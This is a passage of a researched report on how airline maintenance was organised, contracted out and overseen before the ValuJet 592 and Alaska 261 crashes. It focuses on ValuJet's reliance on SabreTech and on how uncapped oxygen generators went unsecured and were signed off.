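# Airline maintenance cost cutting before the ValuJet 592 and Alaska Airlines 261 crashes

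## How airline maintenance is organised, approved and paid for

On 11 May 1996 ValuJet Airlines Flight 592, a Douglas DC-9, caught fire and crashed into the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami. All 110 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them, traced the fire to chemical oxygen generators in a cargo hold (*In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain, ValuJet Airlines Flight 592*, 1997). These canisters make oxygen for passenger masks by a chemical reaction that also heats the shell to about 500 °F. A maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had given the airline live canisters without properly packing or identifying them.

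On 31 January 2000 Alaska Airlines Flight 261, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The jackscrew assembly in the tail had failed. This assembly has a threaded screw and nut that move the horizontal stabiliser to control the aircraft's pitch trim. In *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the NTSB found that the nut's threads had worn away and failed because the airline had not lubricated them enough. This is the Board's "probable cause", its formal finding of what caused the accident. It does not settle legal guilt or liability, and federal law bars the use of the Board's reports in civil suits for damages.

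### The ladder of checks

Airliners receive several levels of scheduled maintenance, from a daily look to an overhaul. The NTSB described the schedule Alaska Airlines used for its MD-80 fleet, a family that includes the MD-83. Mechanics walked round the aircraft after each arrival and did a service check when it stood for eight hours or more at a suitable base. The A check, a light inspection, was due at least every 250 flight hours, and the C check, which opens up far more of the aircraft, was due every 15 months. The letters are conventions, and an airline can rearrange the checks. Alaska did B checks, which sit between the A and C checks, every 350 flight hours in 1985, then dropped them in 1988 and moved their tasks into the other two.

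The industry's recommended C-check interval for the same aircraft was 3,500 flight hours or 15 months, whichever came first. The heaviest overhaul, traditionally called the D check, takes place only once every several years. Mechanics strip the aircraft far enough to inspect its structure. "Heavy maintenance" means C checks and anything heavier.

The unit of a maintenance interval matters as much as the number. If the interval is set in months and the airline starts flying its aircraft more, each part accumulates more flight hours between checks even though the schedule has not changed. An interval set in flight hours avoids this because it tracks use.

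### What the work costs, and two ways to spend less

Maintenance accounted for about 9 per cent of airlines' operating costs worldwide in 2014, or about $62 billion. Aviation Today's *GAO to FAA Look for Airline Performance Metrics to Improve MRO Oversight* (2016) reports these figures from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress. Airlines do most light maintenance themselves but often contract out heavy maintenance.

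Heavy checks are expensive because they tie up a crew of mechanics and a hangar bay for days or weeks. Tramco, one of the largest US maintenance contractors in the 1990s, needed more than 2,000 workers and 450,200 square feet of hangar to handle ten airliners at a time. The airline also loses the use of the aircraft. Alaska flew each MD-80 about 4,775 hours in 15 months, or more than ten hours a day, according to the NTSB's figures for 1996. At that rate, an aircraft misses roughly 145 hours of flying during a two-week check.

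An airline can cut this bill by paying another company to do the work. *Review of Air Carriers' Use of Aircraft Repair Stations* (2003), by the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), the department's internal auditor, gives some hourly labour costs for airframe work. In-house labour cost as much as $83 an hour, compared with $45 to $47 at an outside shop and about $40 at one in Mexico. One airline put the total saving at 30 to 40 per cent. Airlines guard their labour rates closely, so these are reported figures, and they date from after both crashes. Besides saving on wages, an airline that contracts out engine repairs does not have to buy the specialised equipment or stock the parts.

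The airline can also save labour, hangar space and time on the ground by doing the work less often. An interval extension lengthens the flight hours or months allowed between repetitions of a task. If the interval between C checks goes from 12 months to 15, the aircraft has four of them in five years instead of five. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies and inspects airlines and their contractors, describes such adjustment as normal industry practice in *Alaska Airlines Flight 261, N963AS*, its account of the crash. Airlines bundle many small jobs into each check, so extending the interval between checks also extends it for every job in the bundle, unless somebody schedules a job separately.

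Contracting out maintenance or lengthening the intervals between checks to save money is not a lapse in itself. Mechanics at a specialised shop may know an engine better than the airline's own mechanics do, and an interval set cautiously for a new aircraft may turn out to be shorter than necessary.

### Deregulation and the growth of contract maintenance

A federal board controlled US airlines' routes and fares until 1978, when the Airline Deregulation Act began to remove those controls. The Act left the FAA's safety rules in place. Airlines then had to compete on price, and new ones could enter the market.

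New low-cost airlines were multiplying by the mid-1990s. ValuJet began flying in October 1993. Six weeks after its crash, at the House Subcommittee on Aviation's hearing *Aviation Safety* (1996), Representative William Lipinski said he welcomed the new airlines because they served people who could not otherwise fly, but he worried about their rapid growth and emphasis on low cost. Some of their aircraft were 20 or more years old, and some had been parked in the desert for years. Representative James Oberstar asked how the airlines could sell tickets at $39 and $49, and whether cutting meals could account for such fares or they were saving on maintenance. He was reporting a public suspicion, and the NTSB had not yet determined a cause of the crash.

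The growth of contract work is better documented than the reasons for it. GAO's *Aircraft Maintenance* (1990) reported that by October 1990 many airlines were sending a large proportion of their repairs to other airlines or to independent shops, and that the shops were working near capacity. These shops, called repair stations, are maintenance companies that hold an FAA certificate and may work for many airlines. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997) reported that their share of US airlines' maintenance rose from an estimated 37 per cent in 1990 to 46 per cent in 1996. Over the same years, the larger airlines' spending on maintenance rose from $5.3 billion to almost $6.5 billion. If the shares apply to those sums, contract work grew from about $2 billion to $3 billion, while in-house work hardly grew.

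New airlines relied on repair stations most, and GAO named ValuJet, Western Pacific, Reno Air and Frontier as examples. FAA officials told GAO that young airlines do this because they have too little work to make their own shops economical and may want mechanics who already have experience and sound procedures. Reno Air, with 30 aircraft of the types in question, could not justify its own heavy-maintenance base.

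Established airlines contracted out less maintenance, though estimates of how much differ. A United Airlines official estimated for GAO that the airline contracted out about 7 per cent of its maintenance budget in 1996, or some $126 million. The DOT Office of Inspector General, using the accounts that airlines file with the department, put United's share that year at 19 per cent. For the nine largest passenger airlines together, it found 37 per cent in 1996 and 47 per cent in 2002. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2016) put the share at 58 to 64 per cent for 28 airlines in 2010–2014. The Inspector General's and GAO's series cover different groups of airlines and should not be combined into one trend, but the share rises in both.

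### Who is responsible for what

Part 121 of the federal aviation rules makes an airline responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft, even when it contracts out maintenance. GAO explained that the airline must ensure that the repair station follows the airline's manuals as well as the FAA's rules. In the ValuJet case, the NTSB cited two Part 121 provisions on the people who do the work. Section 121.371 lets an airline use only trained, qualified and authorised people for required inspections. Section 121.375 requires the airline "or person performing maintenance" for it to have a training programme, so that whoever judges the adequacy of the work is competent to do so. In *Air Carriers' Outsourcing of Aircraft Maintenance* (2008), the DOT Inspector General described a certificated repair station as an extension of the airline's maintenance organisation.

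The airline audits the repair station, generally every two years, or relies on an audit shared by a group of airlines. It may also post a technical representative there to watch the work on its aircraft.

Part 145 governs repair stations. The FAA inspects an applicant's premises, equipment, staff and procedures before issuing a certificate. The certificate limits the station to particular kinds of work, such as airframes, engines or instruments, and sometimes to particular models. In the 1990s, a domestic certificate lasted until the holder gave it up or the FAA suspended or revoked it, whereas a foreign station had to renew its certificate at least every two years. In 1996, about 2,800 of the nearly 5,000 certified stations worked on airliners.

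The FAA divides its oversight of contract maintenance between inspectors. One oversees the airline and may visit its repair station, but looks only at the work done for that airline. Another oversees the repair station as a whole. GAO examined the workloads of 98 inspectors. The median inspector oversaw 12 repair stations, and most also oversaw flying schools, helicopter operators or air taxis. The FAA met its requirement to inspect each station once a year, but inspectors working alone recorded few of the deficiencies that teams found. GAO compared 19 cases in which a special team and a single inspector had inspected the same large repair station in the same year. The teams found 347 deficiencies, of which the individual inspectors had noted 15. The FAA sends such teams where it already sees a need for attention, so the number of deficiencies is probably higher than is typical of the industry.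 The gap between the two methods is harder to dismiss, because many of the deficiencies were long-standing, such as poor manuals and inadequate training, and were probably present when the individual inspector visited.

### How a maintenance programme is first written

The interval for a task starts life as a recommendation. In 1968 an industry team called the Maintenance Steering Group (MSG) worked out a decision procedure for the minimum maintenance of the new Boeing 747. A second group extended it in 1970 to all new aircraft and engines, and this version is known as MSG-2. It assigns each item to one of three processes, which the NTSB defined as follows:

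- **Hard time:** mechanics remove or overhaul the item at or before a fixed limit, whatever its state.
- **On-condition:** they inspect it periodically against a physical standard and leave it in service if it should last until the next check.
- **Condition monitoring:** the item has no fixed limit or check of this kind, and the airline collects data on failures and acts on what the data show.

The FAA, airlines and manufacturers issued MSG-3 in September 1980, partly because people kept misreading those categories. MSG-3 starts from the consequence of a failure and works towards a task to deal with it. Its logic diagram includes lubrication and servicing, so analysts have to consider them for every item.

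A Maintenance Review Board applies the method to a particular aircraft. An industry steering committee under an FAA chairperson directs working groups from manufacturers and airlines, and the resulting report goes to the FAA for approval. The manufacturer turns the report into a planning document and task cards, usually with the same intervals. The airline then writes its own programme from these documents. The FAA states in its guidance that the board's report contains initial minimum requirements and is not itself a maintenance programme.

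By 1996 the MD-80 had two such reports, one based on MSG-2 and the other on MSG-3. An airline whose programme was based on the MSG-2 report could adopt intervals from the MSG-3 report in coordination with its FAA inspector, and Alaska did so for some tasks. An airline could therefore adopt a longer interval for a single task without changing the rest of its older programme.

Aircraft certification depends on airlines maintaining their aircraft properly. At the NTSB's hearing on Flight 261, an FAA certification engineer testified that the manufacturer must recommend maintenance that preserves the safety of the design, and that the FAA presumes airlines follow those recommendations.

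### Approval, acceptance and the reliability programme

The FAA issues operations specifications to each airline and repair station. An airline's specifications list what it may do and on what conditions. The FAA also assigns principal inspectors to each airline. The principal maintenance inspector oversees maintenance, and another oversees flight operations.

These inspectors can consent to a change by approving it or accepting it. Formal approval requires the airline to submit the document and wait for the FAA to sign it. Under acceptance, the airline may use the document once submitted unless the inspector objects. Official language does not always distinguish the two. The NTSB wrote that Alaska's principal maintenance inspector "reviewed and accepted" a longer lubrication interval in 1996, but its finding on the crash refers to the FAA's "approval" of the extension.

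In April 1996 ValuJet added a procedure for shipping hazardous aircraft parts, such as batteries and fire extinguishers, to its maintenance manual and sent the revision to its principal maintenance inspector at the FAA. Nine days after the crash of Flight 592, the two principal inspectors told the airline to remove the procedure. According to the NTSB, they objected that ValuJet had not properly submitted it to the operations inspector, and that the FAA had neither put it through a security review nor approved it. ValuJet replied that its approved programme already allowed such shipments, but deleted the procedure at the end of May. The procedure did not cover oxygen generators, but a dispatcher on duty on the day of the crash cited it as authority for carrying the company's hazardous parts.

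Many changes of interval need no FAA approval at all, because the airline has a reliability programme. Federal rules require every airline to keep analysing whether its maintenance works. A reliability programme does this with data: unplanned removals of parts, delays and cancellations, pilots' reports, findings in the workshop. A board of the airline's own managers reviews the data and decides whether to add a task, drop it or change its interval. The FAA authorised Alaska's programme in April 1995 through the airline's operations specifications, and its guidelines, which the NTSB reproduced, divided the power to change intervals roughly like this:

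| Change | Whose consent |
|---|---|
| Extending a check, a hard-time overhaul or a structural inspection by up to 10 per cent | The airline alone, with data available to the FAA on request |
| Extending one of these by more than 10 per cent | The local FAA office |
| Extending a single task already at or beyond the manufacturer's interval by more than 10 per cent | The local FAA office |
| Raising a task absent from the review board's report to the manufacturer's interval | The airline alone, however large the increase |
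| Changing intervals fixed when the FAA certified the aircraft's design | The FAA's aircraft certification office |

The 10 per cent limit was calculated from the current interval, not the original one. Seven successive 10 per cent extensions could in theory nearly double the time between checks, provided the airline had data to justify each.

The system depends on those data. They show when a part breaks, delays a flight or draws a complaint from a pilot, but they show gradual wear only if mechanics write down what they measure. Before the Alaska crash, no rule required airlines to record or track their measurements of jackscrew wear.

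## ValuJet's use of contractors for heavy maintenance

ValuJet sold basic air travel at very low fares, without full meals, advance seat assignments, airport clubs or a frequent-flyer scheme. It began flying on 26 October 1993 with two used DC-9s, which made eight flights a day between Atlanta and three cities in Florida. It had 10 aircraft and 70 daily flights by March 1994, and 22 aircraft and 124 daily flights by that December. An FAA team counted 34 aircraft and 228 daily departures in September 1995. According to the NTSB, the fleet had grown to 52 aircraft by the time of the crash, with 44 used for scheduled flights and eight for maintenance, training and spares.

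### Where the low costs came from

The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that ValuJet charged about $59 to fly from Washington to Atlanta, while major airlines typically charged $171. It attributed the low fares to cheap aircraft and low salaries. Lewis Jordan, the airline's president, told Kevin O'Toole, who profiled ValuJet for *Flight International* in mid-1995, that new aircraft at $20 million each had never been an economic option. ValuJet was then spending about $5.5 million on each DC-9, including refurbishment and a kit to quieten the engines. O'Toole noted that the old aircraft cost more in fuel and maintenance but were still much cheaper overall. The business plan therefore allowed for high maintenance bills on each aircraft.

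FlightGlobal reported in the same year that ValuJet's 3,000 workers had the lowest wages in the US airline industry. Pilots earned a base salary of $42,000, though Jordan said bonuses and stock options had brought their earnings to about $94,000 in 1994. The airline issued no paper tickets and sold only about a fifth of its seats through travel agents.

These savings let ValuJet fly one seat one mile for 6.5 cents, less than Southwest Airlines, the model for low-cost carriers, spent. In 1994, its first full year, ValuJet made a net profit of nearly $21 million, and its operating profit was just under 26 per cent of revenue. It needed only 50 passengers on a 113-seat aircraft to break even. Revenue reached $368 million in 1995, according to *AirTran Holdings Inc*, a history of the company that ValuJet later became. Jordan told O'Toole that the airline had no great ambitions for size: "What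 we want to be is profitable."

None of these figures separates maintenance from other costs, so they cannot show whether ValuJet spent less on it than its rivals. Cheap aircraft, low basic pay and direct sales could explain a good part of the $39 fares that Representative Oberstar asked about, even if ValuJet saved nothing on maintenance.

ValuJet's unit cost rose from under 7 cents in 1995 to 9.40 cents in 1997, the year after the crash. Aviation Strategy, an industry newsletter, attributed the rise partly to greater maintenance needs and to structural changes that the FAA required. The rise is consistent with ValuJet having spent too little on maintenance before the crash, but it does not show how much the airline had been saving, because ValuJet had also restarted with only 15 aircraft and had fewer seats over which to spread its overheads.

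### "Sloppiness due to rapid growth"

In June 1994, when ValuJet had 13 aircraft, it hired a senior vice-president to run both flight operations and maintenance. He later told NTSB investigators that he had expected a smoothly running company but found maintenance records "not in great shape" and "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth". He said the director of quality assurance in the maintenance department was "way over his head".

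He said that throughout 1994 the airline added aircraft "as fast as we could get them". Early in 1995 he told the president that getting new aircraft into service had strained the system, and the two men agreed to add no more than 18 to 21 a year. ValuJet seems to have exceeded that limit. In mid-1995 it still expected to end the year with 36 aircraft, but according to the NTSB's report, it increased its DC-9 fleet to 48 that year, 26 more than its total the previous December.

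Anthony Broderick, who had been in charge of safety oversight at the FAA and resigned over the ValuJet affair, similarly told Mead Jennings of *Airline Business* in 1996 that ValuJet had grown too fast, especially from September 1995, "without enough attention to infrastructure". Both men spoke after the crash and had been responsible for some of what they described, which is a reason for caution. Both blamed the pace of expansion, and neither said that anyone had decided to spend less on maintenance.

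### Twenty-one contractors

ValuJet's own mechanics worked at Atlanta and at Washington's Dulles airport. They did the N check, a general service due every two days, as well as the A check every 100 flight hours and the B check every 500. They had neither the equipment nor the authority to do a C check or anything heavier, so contractors did all the heavy checks in their own hangars.

ValuJet told the NTSB that it had contracts with 21 certified facilities. All of them could do N checks, which an aircraft might need while away from base. Eight were also contracted for A checks, and seven for all three of the lighter checks. Only AeroCorp in Lake City, Florida, Zantop in Macon, Georgia, and SabreTech in Miami had contracts for everything up to heavy maintenance. Press counts differed, with the Los Angeles Times reporting 31 outside shops and Jennings reporting 11 firms doing heavy maintenance.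 The NTSB's numbers are better documented because its report lists the checks the facilities did and names the three heavy-maintenance contractors.

ValuJet's reasons for this arrangement must be partly inferred. *AirTran Holdings Inc* says that the airline owned no repair facilities or stocks of spare parts because it wanted to preserve capital, but it also says that contractors did all the maintenance, which the NTSB's account contradicts. Another Los Angeles Times article, *Budget Airlines’ Repairs Endorsed*, argued, as FAA officials did to GAO, that a small airline that hires a repair station in effect shares the cost of a maintenance base with the station's other customers. This argument applied less to ValuJet as it grew. Its fleet passed Reno Air's 30 aircraft in size during 1995, but it did not build its own heavy-maintenance base that year.

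Using many contractors also gave the airline more to coordinate. Its DC-9s had been bought from different owners and came in different versions, and Jennings counted 11 types among about 50 aircraft. In September 1995 FAA inspectors found that one DC-9 had made about 28 flights without its airworthiness and registration certificates. The documents were still at the contractor's base in Lake City, where the aircraft had just had a C check. The NTSB concluded that by February 1996 ValuJet had outgrown its ability to coordinate and oversee its maintenance.

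### SabreTech and the people in its hangar

SabreTech's Miami shop had held a repair station certificate since 1969, for most of that time under other names. It was called DynAir Tech of Florida when ValuJet began using it in 1993. Sabreliner Corporation bought the business in June 1995, and the shop became SabreTech on 1 February 1996. ValuJet began giving it heavy checks in May 1995. Each aircraft had its own contract until 15 September 1995, when the two companies signed a standing Aircraft Maintenance Service Agreement, less than eight months before the crash.

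In early 1996 ValuJet bought three MD-80s and sent them to Miami for modification and maintenance. The oxygen generators that Flight 592 carried came from two of these aircraft.

SabreTech did not employ most of the people in its hangar. It kept a permanent staff and made up the numbers with workers from outside firms, chiefly six companies during the period when it had the three MD-80s. These firms hired and paid the workers, sent SabreTech a weekly invoice, and were responsible for checking that each person had the licence or experience SabreTech had asked for. The NTSB took a count for three dates:

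| Date | SabreTech employees | Workers from labour suppliers | Suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 1995 | 236 | 326 | 58.1% |
| 11 January 1996 | 240 | 257 | 51.7% |
| 8 May 1996 | 265 | 351 | 57.0% |

The permanent staff grew slowly over these months, while the number of supplied workers fell by 69 and then rose by 94. Using supplied workers let SabreTech match its payroll to the work in the hangar, much as ValuJet avoided the cost of a permanent heavy-maintenance crew by contracting out the work.

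SabreTech relied on supplied labour even more for the three ValuJet MD-80s than it did in the shop as a whole. Of the 587 people who logged hours on the aircraft, 442 came from labour suppliers and 145 were SabreTech's own employees. Fewer than half of the 587 held a licence as an airframe or engine mechanic. The licensed share was 65.5 per cent (95 people) among SabreTech's employees, compared with 35.5 per cent (157 people) among the supplied workers.

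This was legal because Part 145 required a licence only of the people directly in charge of a repair station's maintenance. The station could judge everyone else by practical tests or employment records. SabreTech's core crew was also better qualified than the totals suggest, since 34 of the 35 employees assigned to general maintenance were licensed. The totals count people rather than hours, so someone who spent a morning on one aircraft counts as much as someone who worked on all three for weeks. The NTSB did not name temporary labour in its probable cause.

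The figures do show how far removed ValuJet was from the maintenance for which it was responsible. ValuJet relied on SabreTech to provide competent workers, and SabreTech relied on labour suppliers to vouch for three-quarters of the people it assigned to these aircraft. SabreTech's president told the NTSB's public hearing that the company began checking supplied workers' qualifications itself after the accident.

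A ValuJet employee taught the airline's policies and procedures to SabreTech's training manager, who then taught them to others in a two-hour course that 45 people completed. Another 15 took a two-hour ValuJet course for inspectors. SabreTech's permanent staff had some longer courses, including 40 hours of general instruction on the MD-80, which 14 people had completed since 1993. In ValuJet's own shops, every newly hired maintenance employee received at least 32 hours of instruction on each aircraft type, and apprentices worked beside an experienced mechanic for about 18 months. Neither company taught SabreTech's workers to recognise or ship hazardous materials.

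### What the agreement let ValuJet do

Soon after signing the agreement, ValuJet sent SabreTech its general maintenance manual, its routine work cards, a list of the cards required for each check, and the DC-9 technical manuals on microfilm. ValuJet specified the work, while SabreTech supplied the workers and supervision.

Article 8.30 of the agreement allowed ValuJet to post technical representatives in the hangar, but they could not supervise or control the SabreTech employees working on its aircraft. There were reasonable arguments for this clause, since SabreTech held its own FAA certificate and had to answer for its own workers, and a mechanic who takes orders from two companies may not know which to follow. But a representative who saw a job going wrong had to take the matter to SabreTech's managers. Representatives could still watch the work, and under the airline's maintenance manual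 they were to see that it "has been completed satisfactorily" and the paperwork done.

ValuJet's vice-president of heavy maintenance testified that the representatives were responsible both for keeping projects on schedule and for seeing that the work met the contract's specifications. These duties could conflict, because an airline that is adding flights wants its aircraft back promptly. The representatives made spot checks and reported the results to the quality assurance department.

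Under its FAA-approved inspection manual, SabreTech either returned a customer's scrapped parts to the customer or disposed of them on the customer's behalf "by indicated standards". Sending a worn-out part back to the airline was therefore routine, and it required less of SabreTech than safely disposing of a hazardous one.

### The audits and the three representatives

ValuJet first inspected the Miami shop in February 1994, using a general checklist about its layout and technical capacity. The shop did its first heavy check for the airline more than a year later. ValuJet did not audit the shop in depth until 9 February 1996, nine months after the heavy checks began and nearly five months after signing the standing agreement.

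For this audit ValuJet used a checklist from the Coordinating Agency for Supplier Evaluation, a non-profit body that airlines set up to share the work of inspecting their suppliers. The list covered training, inspection, storage, shipping and scrapped parts, among other areas. The auditors found six sets of discrepancies:

- SabreTech did not display its certificate where the public could see it.
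- Its copy of ValuJet's maintenance manual was current, but the record of revisions was not. Staff corrected this on the spot.
- Technical data lay in various places around the facility, pending the completion of a library.
- The manual did not adequately document the programme for parts and materials with a limited shelf life.
- Labels on spray bottles did not adequately identify the contents.
- SabreTech did not keep records for seven years of the life-limited parts it scrapped, and did not record their part numbers, serial numbers and dates of scrapping.

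Most of these concern paperwork and housekeeping, and none concerns the quality of work on an aircraft. The last is more serious than it looks, because it meant that SabreTech could not reliably account for parts that had reached the end of their permitted life. It came to light the month work began on the MD-80s, and most of the oxygen generators in two of those aircraft had passed their 12-year limit.

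ValuJet asked SabreTech for a written response within 30 days. On 20 March its auditors returned and found that SabreTech had updated the shelf-life programme but had not corrected some of the other discrepancies. ValuJet had received no letter by 15 April, when it wrote again and allowed ten business days. It had still received no response by 11 May, the day of the crash. The next audit was due by 30 April 1998, because ValuJet's operations specifications allowed up to 24 months between audits.

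On paper the airline had kept to that interval, since the 1994 inspection and the 1996 audit were two years apart. In between, SabreTech had changed owners and gone from occasional jobs to heavy maintenance under a standing agreement, changes that a calendar-based schedule did not take into account. ValuJet said that a quality assurance representative also visited its contractors periodically between audits.

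The three technical representatives assigned to the MD-80s handled day-to-day oversight. Two were contractors from separate consulting firms in Alabama and Florida, and the third was a permanent ValuJet employee. One consultant started at seven each morning. He checked the paperwork for non-routine jobs, checked some work cards at random, and walked round the aircraft talking to mechanics. The other handled planning, scheduling and paperwork, and said he did not normally work around the aircraft. The ValuJet employee walked round the aircraft inspecting the work and checking it against the contract. Every morning there was a conference call with the vice-president of heavy maintenance in Atlanta and the representatives at other contractors.

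ValuJet had three representatives in the hangar, but only two of them regularly looked at the aircraft, while several hundred people worked on the planes. The NTSB found that despite the audit and the representatives there was "limited ongoing oversight" of the work. For example, the representatives did not discover that SabreTech's workers had signed for safety caps that nobody had fitted to the generators.

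### ValuJet's defence and the NTSB's standard

David Gentry, ValuJet's maintenance chief, said the company accepted blame for the accident but, according to Time, insisted that fitting the caps and packing the shipment properly had been SabreTech's job. In 1996, after newspapers obtained an interim FAA report on ValuJet's maintenance, Jordan told Karen Walker of *Flight International* that some findings were troubling at first reading, but that inspectors would find many similar items at any major airline they examined so intensively.

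Others in the industry defended contract maintenance in general. Jess Coker of TranStar, which was then trying to start an airline in Dallas, told Jennings that it was "the only way that small carriers can operate". Broderick, who had criticized ValuJet's growth, said that contract maintenance was not inherently inferior to an airline's own.

The NTSB agreed with Gentry that airlines can contract out many of their functions successfully and that a certified contractor bears independent responsibility for its work, and it listed SabreTech's failure first in the probable cause. It disagreed with him about the airline's remaining duties. The Board held that ValuJet was still responsible for its aircraft and should have overseen SabreTech to the same extent as its own departments and employees. That meant verifying that SabreTech had the right equipment and procedures, that its workers were qualified,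 and that they were using the equipment and following the procedures. An audit every two years can check the equipment and procedures and sample the workers' qualifications, but verifying that workers use the equipment and follow the procedures requires someone to watch the work.

The first draft by the Board's staff named the shortcomings of the FAA and SabreTech as the probable causes, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported. The version the Board adopted added ValuJet's failure to oversee its contractors as a third. Evidently, even the investigators could disagree about how much a customer must check when it hires a certified specialist.

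After the crash, the FAA wrote part of the NTSB's standard into a bulletin that required airlines to audit contractors that did substantial maintenance and continuously ensure that they followed the airline's procedures. The agency said the bulletin was needed because some airlines had recently tended to overlook their responsibility for contractors' work. The cost of this supervision reduces the saving from contracting out, and Jim Ryan, an analyst at Salomon Brothers, expected it to affect small carriers most. ValuJet responded by planning to use fewer maintenance contractors and said it might hire a major airline to do its heavy maintenance.

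## How live oxygen generators came to be loaded on Flight 592

The chemical oxygen generators in Flight 592's forward hold were waste from two of the MD-80s in SabreTech's hangar. The plane itself, a DC-9, had none of its own.

### What a generator and its safety cap do

On an MD-80, the generators sit behind panels above or beside the passengers. Each is a stainless-steel cylinder, and the three-mask size is about ten inches long and weighs 1.7 pounds. If the cabin loses pressure, the panels open and the masks drop. Pulling on a mask also pulls a thin cord, the lanyard, which draws out a retaining pin with a force of one to four pounds. A spring-loaded hammer then strikes a percussion cap containing a small explosive charge. This starts a reaction that breaks down the sodium chlorate core into salt and oxygen for at least 15 minutes and heats the shell.

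The safety cap covers the percussion cap so that the hammer cannot set it off. New generators arrive with their safety caps on. Mechanics remove the safety caps after installing the generators and finishing a test in which the masks drop. A generator taken out of an aircraft years later therefore has no safety cap, and only the pin holds back the hammer.

According to the NTSB, the manufacturer, Scott Aviation, set a 12-year limit on a generator's life because it was concerned about the mechanical soundness of the core, not because the chemicals change. A generator that has "expired" but has not been "expended", or fired, can still produce heat and oxygen.

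### ValuJet's work card and Alaska's

ValuJet ordered the replacement of all the generators on the two aircraft under its routine work card 0069. The card was part of a maintenance package that the airline had bought from McDonnell Douglas. ValuJet had not altered it and had never used it before. It warned of the heat from a live generator, and the second of its seven steps read: "If generator has not been expended, install shipping cap on firing pin." (A shipping cap is the same thing as a safety cap.)

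The card left out the eighth step in the manufacturer's maintenance manual, which was to store or dispose of the generator. The manual prohibited disposal until someone had fired the generator and used up its core. To fire it, a mechanic was to clamp it in a non-flammable holder, clear away anything combustible, pull the pin and let it cool. The spent canister still contained barium oxide and asbestos and needed special disposal. SabreTech had the manual, but the card referred mechanics only to a different chapter, which did not cover storage or disposal.

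Alaska Airlines' card for the same job required mechanics to discharge every generator they removed and explained how to do it. They also had to label the spent canisters as hazardous waste, keep them at the removal site, and notify the airline's environmental affairs manager immediately. Alaska had followed this procedure since 1992, and American Airlines had required disposal of expired generators since 1994.

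Delta and Trans World Airlines instead fitted caps or clips to the live generators and shipped them to their main bases as declared hazardous cargo, which they were authorised to carry. Delta had two fires among these packages in Atlanta in December 1995. Its investigators believed that somebody had started the first deliberately, and that a half-inserted safety clip had probably fallen out before the second. In January 1996 Delta began requiring its stations to discharge generators on the spot, after which they could not start a fire.

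SabreTech's mechanics skipped a step on ValuJet's work card and might have skipped one on Alaska's too. But Alaska's procedure, unlike ValuJet's, could be done without parts the shop didn't stock, and some of the mechanics had already discharged generators on purpose. If they had discharged them all, the later shipping ticket would have been correct in describing the generators as "empty."

### The missing caps

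SabreTech's crews began removing generators around mid-March 1996. They took 72 from one aircraft and about as many from the other, roughly 144 in all. Mechanics reported that about six had been fired. There is no record that anyone fired the other 138 or so.

The second step on the card, fitting caps, should have made these generators safe to handle. SabreTech's Miami shop had not done this job before and had no caps in stock. Under its agreement with ValuJet, the airline was to supply such unusual parts unless the companies arranged otherwise. Nobody obtained any caps. One mechanic said that he and others had discussed using the caps from the new generators, but those had to stay on until the mask test at the end of the job. The test would have freed a cap from each new generator, but by then the old generators had been in cardboard boxes for weeks.

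One mechanic wrapped each lanyard round its cylinder and taped down the end, while another cut lanyards off with a colleague's help. Both improvised methods made it harder to pull the pin by accident, but neither protected the percussion cap if the pin came out. The new generators carried a label that began "THIS UNIT GETS HOT!" and included an instruction to fit a safety cap when removing the generator. Scott had put the label only on generators made since 1988, so most of the old ones, which dated from 1979 and 1980, did not have it.

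Seventy-two people logged about 910 hours on the task. SabreTech had no consistent way of briefing an incoming shift and did not track which tasks each shift had done, so a mechanic taking over could not tell from any record whether the previous shift had dealt with the caps.

### Signing for work that nobody had done

A mechanic had to sign the work card to certify that the job was complete. The man who signed for one aircraft on 30 April had taken over from another shift and had removed only about ten generators himself. He told investigators that his lead mechanic had instructed him to "go out there and sell this job". He took this to mean he should sign the cards and get an inspector to sign where necessary. The man who signed for the other aircraft on 5 May had removed 30 to 35 generators. He knew they needed caps but had not checked whether anyone had fitted them.

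Both men said they had been thinking about whether the aircraft was fit to fly. Its oxygen system probably was, because the new generators were in place. But their signatures also covered the removed parts, which no longer affected that aircraft and could endanger another.

ValuJet did not class the task as a "required inspection item", a category for work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly, so card 0069 needed no inspector's signature. SabreTech's own non-routine cards for the job did need one. The inspector who signed the non-routine card for the second aircraft said he knew that the caps were missing. He said he had raised the matter with a lead mechanic and signed after hearing that it would be taken care of "in stores", the parts department.

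The time pressure is partly documented. On 26 April SabreTech wrote in a memorandum that "all Maintenance Personnel including Management are required to work 7 days", including days off, until the three MD-80s had gone. One mechanic said they were working 12-hour shifts. According to the mechanics, work on the two aircraft was due to finish on 24 and 30 April, and SabreTech owed ValuJet $2,500 for each day an aircraft was late. One left on 1 May, a day late, and the other on 9 May, 15 days late.

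This pressure explains the signatures better than it explains the missing caps, because mechanics had already been removing generators without fitting caps for about six weeks when the memorandum came out. The first signature came four days after the memorandum. The remark about selling the job is one man's recollection. None of the workers' accounts describes anyone refusing to buy caps because of their cost.

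### Who knew about the caps

Investigators heard accounts that cannot all be true.

| Witness | Account |
|---|---|
| Mechanic who signed on 5 May | Knew that caps were necessary and heard a colleague raise it with a supervisor |
| The colleague | The supervisor told him that the company had no caps |
| The supervisor | Nobody ever mentioned caps to him |
| Inspector on the same aircraft | Told a lead mechanic, whom he could not identify, and heard that both the supervisor and ValuJet's representative knew |
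| Three other people who signed the cards | Did not know that caps were an issue |
| One of ValuJet's technical representatives | Saw generators without caps on about 10 April and told mechanics that they were dangerous |
| ValuJet's two other representatives and a visiting quality inspector | Saw no removed generators and knew of no problem |

ValuJet's representative also said that he told a lead mechanic to dispose of the generators with SabreTech's other hazardous waste. He said he later asked a SabreTech inspector, a supervisor and the project manager to have a box of them moved from a rack beside the aircraft, and that the box was removed a little over three weeks after his first warning. The three men denied that he had approached them.

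The mechanics' story about the supervisor later gained some official support. In *United States of America v. SabreTech, Inc*, the appeal court's opinion in the criminal case against the company, Dubina (2001) stated as fact that a mechanic asked his supervisor about the caps and was told to set the old generators aside and carry on working, but the outcome of the appeal did not depend on this point. After the crash, those who said they had given a warning had as much reason to say so as the others had to deny receiving one.

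### From the hangar to the aircraft

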